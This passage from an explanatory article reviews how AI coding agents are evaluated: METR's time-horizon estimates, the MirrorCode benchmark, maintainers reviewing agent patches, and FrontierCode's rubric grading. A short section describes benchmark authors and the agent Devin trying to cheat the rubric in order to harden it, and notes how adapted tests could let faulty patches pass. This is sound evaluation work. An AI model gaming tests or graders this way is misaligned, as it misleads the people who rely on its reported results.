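The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had never seen the projects before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who have to work out how the code fits together before they can change anything. An employee who has worked on a project for years may need much less time. A job that takes a company's own staff two hours could therefore be a much longer task on METR's scale.

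METR designed the tasks this way so that people and agents would start with the same information. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes one of the main advantages of experienced staff.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of the tasks in its suite, often because nobody succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

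METR's estimates of how long a task takes people also leave out failed attempts, which makes tasks look easier than they are. If one person finishes in four hours, another in nine, and a third gives up after ten, METR uses the geometric mean of the first two times, which is six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for failed attempts, which raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

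### One model, several horizons

METR published a sensitivity analysis in March 2026, after it had found an error in its own calculation. The software had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to them:

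| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The standard formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

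Giving every model the same slope reduces this problem. Of the curves METR tried, the shared-slope curve best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of prediction. So there is a good case that about eight hours was the better estimate.

*Errors in human times.* METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on average, since overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to appear among the longest. To estimate the effect, METR added more error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and projected the trend back to zero error. This gave the 7 h 38 min in the table, but METR warns against relying on it.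 Adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

About 15% of the tasks have public instructions and solutions, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 the horizon fell by 40%. Most of that drop came from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at each of them, compared with 0% to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

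METR suspects that this pattern is genuine and shows how much a few tasks can matter, though contamination could also explain it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar tasks elsewhere, in which the aim is to make something run faster or score higher. In either case, this small group of tasks accounts for most of a difference of nearly five hours.

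*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Every estimate in the table falls inside that interval, though the last one barely does. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

### Is the trend more reliable than the horizons?

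METR's best-known chart plots horizons against model release dates. In the original version, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect this rate. ErnestScribbler found that if the people METR timed were faster or slower than average by a typical amount, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

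That reanalysis kept the same tasks, but changing the tasks affects the estimates more. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler also points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well. The public data can't rule this out.

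Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Over the whole suite, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, but difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

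They also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a good measure of how fast models are improving at these tasks, even where the conversion into human hours is poor.

Hours of human work can fail completely as a measure of capability for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time was only weakly related to models' success at understanding videos. A task can take a person a long time because it is difficult or because there is a lot of it, and the two may go together more often in software than in most other work.

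### The ceiling

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. The longest tasks in version 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and there are few of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

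Solving one more long task can greatly change an agent's estimated time horizon. If an agent solves 60% of 30-hour tasks and the slope is 0.6, the curve reaches 50% at about 59 hours. If it solves 70%, the curve reaches 50% at about 123 hours. With ten tasks of that length, solving one more would therefore double the horizon. The suite has no tasks long enough to check either estimate, and METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was even longer, at more than 270 hours.

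METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks with much longer estimated human times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's new tasks extend the scale to longer tasks, but they also make it more dependent on experts' guesses about how long people would take.

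The update also included open-ended tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the best recent models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

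In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that some models benefit more than others from producing more text. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion that this might explain why different measures of AI progress have recently diverged. METR calls the idea a hypothesis and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, how much text evaluators let models produce could change which model has the longer time horizon.

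### Rebuilding whole programs

Writing a task that takes weeks to complete, along with its tests, is expensive. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and released in June 2026, avoids much of this work by using existing programs. As in ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a whole program from its behaviour, without seeing the original code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including command-line utilities, biology and compression tools, and interpreters, which run code written in a programming language.

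The benchmark grades an attempt by running the new program on a set of inputs and checking that its output exactly matches the original program's. Some of these tests are hidden from the agent, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers. The agent also has no internet access.

The best-known result is the rebuilding of gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a command for editing dates. This counts as a failure under the strict rule, but Epoch AI treats the program as nearly perfect, which is reasonable because the result is meant to show how large a project an agent can handle.

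The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. According to Import AI (2026), Epoch AI and METR calculated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

Budgets are much larger than in most coding benchmarks. One run on a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The public leaderboard now uses the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, with three runs per task. If every run cost as much as the gotree run, testing one model would cost about $23,000. The leaderboard also stops each run after seven days. The original paper used all 25 programs and had no time limit, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

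Models may have seen the original programs in training, because the code is public. Epoch AI tested for this and found that agents had rebuilt some programs with no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that models seemed to have memorised. Memorisation could still raise the average score, and Epoch AI accepts that it can't rule this out. Three of the programs are private, which helps only if their original code is also hard to find.

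### How typical are MirrorCode's projects?

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results in April as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that would take a human engineer weeks. The results support that claim for gotree if the estimate of human time is roughly right. But nobody timed an engineer on the task, and the high end of the estimate is more than eight times the low end.

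Human time may also exaggerate how hard such a project is for an agent. An engineer would spend much of that time writing thousands of lines of fairly ordinary code, which agents write very quickly. An engineer could probably also build some of gotree's 40 commands separately, and METR excludes work from its long tasks if people could easily divide it into independent pieces. Gotree's commands are not fully independent, because they have to handle the same kinds of data, but two weeks on it may require less planning than two weeks spent tracing one fault through a complicated system.

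Having a precise standard makes a larger difference. The original program defines everything the new one should do, including in rare cases that its developers may have taken years to discover. An agent can compare its output with known examples and correct a mistake before building on it. MirrorCode closely matches some real projects, such as moving an old program to a new language while keeping its behaviour the same.

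Most long projects have no finished version to copy. Someone has to find out what users need, choose between designs, and change the plan when a choice turns out badly, which may not be clear for months. Like the other benchmarks that rely on tests, MirrorCode does not measure this work or whether the code is clean.

The limited evidence from less precisely defined work is less favourable to agents. METR has found that they do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

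Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates how much longer horizons are on self-contained tasks than on companies' own work. Naam converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the converted horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements. The companies' staff may also have given agents some impossible tasks, which would shorten the internal horizons. The gap would still be large if the ratios were several times too high, so a horizon measured on self-contained tasks may not apply to a company's own work.

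## What happens when maintainers review the code themselves?

In most benchmarks, a clumsy patch scores the same as a neat one if both pass the hidden tests. In an ordinary project, another programmer reads each patch before it enters the main code, a practice called *code review*. METR had maintainers review agents' patches that had already passed the tests.

### What reviewers look for

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But in a sample of 570 review comments, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small errors of logic, while 29% suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read or removing unused parts. At Google, the main goal of review is to keep code readable and easy to maintain, according to Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs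 in *Critique*.

The *Contributing* guide for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library in METR's study, requires two core developers to approve each pull request. Hidden tests check few of the reviewers' criteria. They ask whether the project wants the change, whether its names and design fit the rest of the library, and whether users' existing programs will still work. They also expect documentation and new tests.

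In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. This is a good reason to have a project's own maintainers review the code instead of hired engineers.

### METR's maintainer study

In a March 2026 study, METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest, a tool for running tests. They reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check.

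The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference solutions, which people had written and the projects had merged years before. METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the patches, but not where any particular patch came from. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as in normal review, and either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR treated every patch that had failed the tests as rejected.

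After an adjustment for how strict the reviewers were with the human patches, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the average test score was about 58%, and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23% of the issues, or 33% after the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, maintainers would not have merged about two in five of the patches that passed the tests, a share METR describes as roughly half.

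The reviewers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed:

- *Core functionality*: the patch did not properly solve the problem in the issue.
- *Breaking other code*: the patch solved the problem but damaged something else.
- *Code quality*: the patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's standards.

Some patches passed the tests but were rejected by maintainers for broken or missing functionality. Better tests could catch these faults, but better tests of behaviour would not catch poor code quality. The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but reviewers also found more functional faults in its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly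 improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

METR also examined whether the gap was growing as models improved:

| Analysis | Gap in points (standard error) | Growth of the gap in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Without GPT-5, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
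| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap appears in every row, but METR thinks the evidence that it is widening is weak. GPT-5 was one of the newest models and had poor code quality, so leaving it out removes more than half of the apparent growth. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

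METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about eight minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. SWE-bench tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for a precise estimate, but the difference is large.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had once merged. Without this baseline, a reader might blame the agents for every rejection, when some of them come from strict or inconsistent reviewers. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68:

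adjusted acceptance = observed acceptance / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every reference solution passes the tests.

The division gives the right answer if reviewers mistakenly reject 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. But reviewers probably do accept some bad patches. Suppose they accept 34% of an agent's patches overall, including 10% of the bad ones. The true share of good patches is then (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, so the adjusted figure of 50% is too high.

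The first condition could fail in either direction. Maintainers may have recognised some human patches, since these are already part of their projects. If so, they probably accepted more of them, which makes the baseline too high and the adjusted scores too low. The projects' standards may also have risen since the human patches were merged. In that case, maintainers were right to reject some of the 32% by today's standards, and the adjusted score estimates what the projects would have accepted back then.

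The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% margin is about 13 points either way, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. As the baseline goes from 55% to 81%, the ends of that range, the gap between tests and maintainers would grow from about 16 points to about 30. The gap would disappear only if the baseline were about 39%.

Reviewers also rated how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, and roughly 85% of them were rated at least 80%, so many of the rejected ones needed only small changes. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the agents still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so objections to minor details cannot explain most of the gap.

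### One wrong rejection in 27 issues

METR assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. Maintainers would merge a failed patch for only one of those issues. OpenAI, by contrast, found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

The two samples are very different. OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have unfair tests. METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, and an agent can fail an ordinary task simply because its patch is wrong.

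OpenAI's engineers also looked for something different from METR. They looked for tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR looked for patches good enough to merge that the tests had rejected. If an unfair test rejected a patch that worked but was too clumsy to merge, OpenAI's audit would count that against the task, but METR's check would not count it.

METR measured the rate of wrong rejections on only 27 issues, so its result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. METR repeated its analysis using the measured rate and got similar results, but a much higher rate would narrow the gap.

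### What the reviewers could not do

A programmer whose patch is rejected normally reads the comments and tries again. The agents got one attempt, while the human patches had already been through review before their projects merged them. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot meet maintainers' standards. It expects better instructions would fix many of the quality problems.

The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on each pull request, because these no longer worked on the old versions of the code. METR told them that the patches had passed tests. It asked them to ignore missing tests and removed leftover debugging files, both of which helped the agents.

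The issues were old and small, and their reference solutions changed about 17 lines on average. All the patches came from a single harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Newer models may write code that maintainers like better, so the 24-point gap should not be subtracted from the scores of models released in 2026.

### The earlier comparison

The March study improved on a smaller one, in which METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent passed the original tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge.

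Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting problems. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting symbols such as emoji. The agent's function worked, but it was longer than the human version, checked its inputs unnecessarily, and did not use a counting function that the project already had. METR estimated that fixing the patch would take 15 minutes.

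The average estimate for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers needed for an issue. An agent's patch can therefore save time even if nobody would merge it as it stands. But the estimates were rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects and knew that an agent had written the code. They compared each patch with the human version but did not judge the human versions by the same standard, so the study had no baseline for how strict they were. The later study corrected all three weaknesses.

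### Experts as judges of research

For some work, nobody can write tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

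The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first ideas resembled those of the original authors. But it dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. In one paper, it tried a few signals that might have solved the problem, and when they failed, it concluded that no such signal existed. The original author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An automatic check that the code ran and the results could be reproduced would have missed these problems.

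The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in detail. But they knew an agent had written it, may have preferred their own methods, and were co-authors of the study. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw many of the same failures. They have published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that other experts can check the verdicts.

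### Blinding, more reviewers and more rounds

*Blinding* means not telling reviewers who wrote a patch. Authorship can affect the decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a case from the project crewAI in which the same deletion of code was merged under a person's name but stalled under a bot's account. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021) hid authors' names in 5,217 reviews by 300 engineers at Google. Reviewers could often guess the author anyway, and METR accepts that its maintainers may have recognised an agent's style.

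Google's *Using research to make code review more equitable* reports that reviews took about as long and were about as good when the author's name was hidden. Hiding the name does make it harder for a reviewer to talk to the author. It also makes the test less like real practice. The scikit-learn project, for example, asks people not to submit pull requests from fully automated tools and may close them regardless of quality, so a blind review measures the quality of the code but not its chances of being merged.

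A second reviewer would show how much a verdict depends on who gives it. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that in two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, 15% to 37% of patches with several review scores had conflicting scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees of the AI conference NeurIPS judged the same research papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

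METR had only one maintainer judge each patch, so it can't tell whether rejections reflect inconsistency between maintainers or high standards. An old human patch probably falls short of current standards if two maintainers both reject it, but a split verdict may be a matter of taste. The number of approvals required also affects how many patches are accepted. If reviewers decided independently and each accepted 68% of the human patches, only 46% would get the two approvals that scikit-learn requires.

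Maintainers are scarce, but a language model can repeat a review cheaply. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, GPT-6 Astra judges each submission four times, and at least three verdicts must be favourable. This reduces random variation, but the model may make the same mistake all four times, whereas two people are more likely to notice different things.

Letting agents revise their code over several rounds of review would make the test much more like real work. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that agents' pull requests succeed when the agent responds to specific comments and moves towards what the reviewers want. Revision would also show whether an agent can fix its quality problems after one comment or whether they persist after several.

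Adding a second reviewer and a round of revision would take far more of the maintainers' time. If each review took 20 minutes, METR's 343 reviews would have taken about 114 hours, and a second reviewer for every patch would add another 114. Reviewing one revision of each of the roughly 160 agent patches that passed the tests but were rejected would add about 53 hours per reviewer.

Reviewers' comments also help the agent. A reviewer who writes "use the existing counting function" has supplied part of the solution, so an agent would score higher with a reviewer who comments more. Evaluators who allow revision should therefore report how many patches were accepted after each round and how much time reviewers spent. An agent that gets most patches accepted after four long reviews may save a project less work than one that gets fewer accepted on the first attempt.

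## Can reviewers' standards be turned into an automatic rubric?

METR needed maintainers to read every patch, and each new model would need a new round of reviews. For FrontierCode, maintainers instead write their requirements for a patch in advance, and a program applies them to any number of attempts. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, also sells a coding agent called Devin.

Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in version 1.0. In those 6,000 or more hours, they could have reviewed 18,000 patches by hand at 20 minutes each. Cognition grades five patches per task, or 750 in all, for each model at each effort setting. The rubrics therefore save time over manual review after 24 combinations of model and setting, or about five models with five settings each.

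### How maintainers write the criteria

A maintainer chooses a piece of work that may have taken several pull requests, or writes a new request. The agent gets a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, together with the project's rules for testing, formatting and style. The agent has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

The maintainer then divides the criteria into *blockers*, which a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, and non-blockers, such as readability, which only affect the mark. FrontierCode has several ways to check them:

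- *Injected tests* are hidden tests that the grader adds to the repository and runs. Other commands build the project and check its formatting.
- *The agent's own tests* must fail on the old, faulty code. If they pass there, they can't detect the fault.
- *Scope limits* restrict which files the patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that a change stays within a particular function.
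- *Adapted tests* allow for different designs. A language model edits the hidden tests, or the program, to match the names and error messages in the agent's patch, and then the tests run as usual.
- *Model-judged quality* covers matters such as readability and the project's conventions. A language model reads the patch and scores it against a written instruction.

Adapted tests address the problem in pylint-4551, where a correct patch failed because it lacked a function with a particular name. But if the model edits a test's expected result as well as the function name, a faulty patch could pass.

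The check on the agent's own tests is also easy to satisfy. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version for tasks in which agents write tests for existing code. The tests must pass on the working program and fail after the grader empties the body of the relevant function. The function still exists, so a test has to check what it does. Tests that meet this requirement can still miss subtle errors.

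### From criteria to a score

If a patch meets every blocker, its score is:

score = total weight of the criteria it meets / total weight of all criteria

If it fails any blocker, it scores zero. One of the published tasks comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The rubric below is invented, except that the fourth criterion is a real blocker:

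| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear with the right prefix on standard error | yes | 4 |
| The project builds and its old tests pass | yes | 2 |
| The agent's new tests fail on the old code | yes | 1 |
| Warnings of several lines go through `LOG_WARNING` as one message | yes | 1 |
| The patch changes no unrelated files | no | 1 |
| A comment explains the new function | no | 1 |

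A patch that lacks only the comment scores 9 out of 10, or 90%. A patch that fails only the fourth criterion also meets 90% of the rubric by weight, but it scores zero. A patch that meets all the blockers and nothing else scores 80%.

Real results suggest that scores depend almost entirely on the blockers. Cognition (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 53.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, with a pass rate (the share of patches that met every blocker) of 57.6%. The passing patches must have earned about 93% of the marks on average, so missed non-blockers lowered the model's score by less than four points. The choice of weights therefore matters much less than the choice of blockers.

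The pass rate doesn't show how many patches failed on quality rather than behaviour. Raghavendra and colleagues report the two separately for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Every model they compared passed the tests on 60% to 80% of the tasks. The share of patches that met all the essential rubric criteria was 15 to 40 percentage points lower, often because the agent had left old code behind or hadn't finished the reorganisation.

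### When should a preference block a merge?

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed the fourth criterion in the jsonschema task. When a warning had several lines, it called `LOG_WARNING` for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING`. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

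There is a good case for making this a blocker, because the task was to handle all warnings in one place and the patch only partly does so. A preference about spacing or a variable name would be a weaker reason to block the patch, since the change would achieve its purpose either way.

A score of zero is still harsh for a fault that a reviewer could explain in one sentence and the agent could probably correct in a minute. It fairly reflects whether the maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, but gives little indication of how much work remains. The same patch would score 90% if the maintainer had classed the criterion as a non-blocker. Another maintainer might well have done so, since METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

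### Attacking the rubric before using it

Lu and colleagues have each task's author test whether the rubric is too lenient or too rigid. The author first imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with incomplete work, and the coding agent Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid.

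These attempts test whether good patches pass and bad ones fail, but a rubric also has to rank patches that work. The author therefore writes four solutions of varying quality, meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. If a clumsy solution scores as high as a neat one, the author can add a criterion or change the weights. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve some tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear.

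The four solutions come from the person who wrote the rubric, so they show only that the rubric reproduces that person's ranking. A stronger check would have a second maintainer of the same project rank agents' patches without seeing the rubric, then compare that ranking with the rubric's.

### Do language models judge code as people do?

Studies of judges usually report *Cohen's kappa* or a close relative, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

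kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each accept half of the patches at random, they will agree half the time. If they actually agree on 80% of them, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Reviewers don't agree very well without a shared rubric. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google in which three engineers judged 52 patches for five bugs. When they used rubrics they had written separately, their agreement (kappa) was 0.31. When each engineer judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, agreement with their own earlier verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Three new engineers who shared carefully written rubrics reached 0.66. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in the criteria,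 and agreeing on them in advance helped.

Shi and colleagues then gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a rubric for each bug and asked it to judge 115 patches. Three people judged the same patches and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The model accepted 41 of the 44 patches that the people judged valid, but also 22 of the 71 they judged invalid, for a kappa of 0.57. At those rates, an agent with a true success rate of 38% would score 55%. Kappa was 0.75 on the 81 patches where all three people had agreed from the start, so the model did worse on the patches that people also found hard to judge.

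A model drafted the rubrics for that test, and engineers had to correct 44 of the 50. Most corrections removed unnecessary demands, and some removed requirements that only a copy of the reference solution would meet. With the uncorrected drafts, the judge's kappa fell to 0.38, and the judge rejected a third of the valid patches. This is good evidence for having maintainers work on the criteria, although the study covered only bugs found by Google's automatic checking tools.

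Models seem to agree with people better on narrow questions. Raghavendra and colleagues tell the judge model to decide only whether a patch has a stated property, not to give its own opinion of the patch's quality. On 200 such decisions, three models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.78 to 0.88. *ProjDevBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 for decisions on whether code broke an explicit rule.

The results are weaker for broader judgements. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a model counted problems in 100 patches under 18 aspects of quality. Its counts correlated with those of two experienced developers at 0.395 to 0.684. *Trace2Eval* (2026) scores code on 11 aspects and reports that on several of them, but not all, its judges agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

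Specific questions therefore make taste easier to grade, but a rubric can't cover faults that its author didn't foresee. A model reviewing without a rubric might find some of these faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best model identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Models did much worse on private company code.

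Lu and colleagues don't report how often FrontierCode's judges agree with maintainers, and such omissions are common. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers on evaluating agents and finds that 26 give no measure of agreement corrected for chance. It proposes a minimum agreement of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for deployment decisions, on a scale similar to kappa. Even perfect agreement would not prove that a criterion should be a blocker, because a model and a person can both apply a bad rule correctly.

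### Version 2.0 and its lower scores

In October 2026, Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and speed improvements. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines, and the tasks have 43% more blockers.

Many of the new criteria concern *thoroughness*. They cover requirements that the instructions don't state but that the agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Programmers expect this of each other, and an agent that needs every requirement spelled out saves them less work.

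But OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests enforced a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer. A thoroughness criterion avoids this fault only if a capable programmer would have thought of the requirement, which is a matter of judgement. Version 2.0 may also be stricter than maintainers are in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's reviews found mistakes in the original, so some maintainers evidently merged patches that version 2.0 would reject.

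Extra blockers make it harder for a bad patch to pass, but they also give the grader more chances to fail a good one. Suppose a rubric has ten blockers, and the grader wrongly fails a good patch on each of them 3% of the time. If these errors are independent, a good patch passes all ten 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). With 14 blockers, this falls to 65%. The error rate may be lower than 3% for injected tests and higher for model judges.

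Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed on both versions, including these four:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

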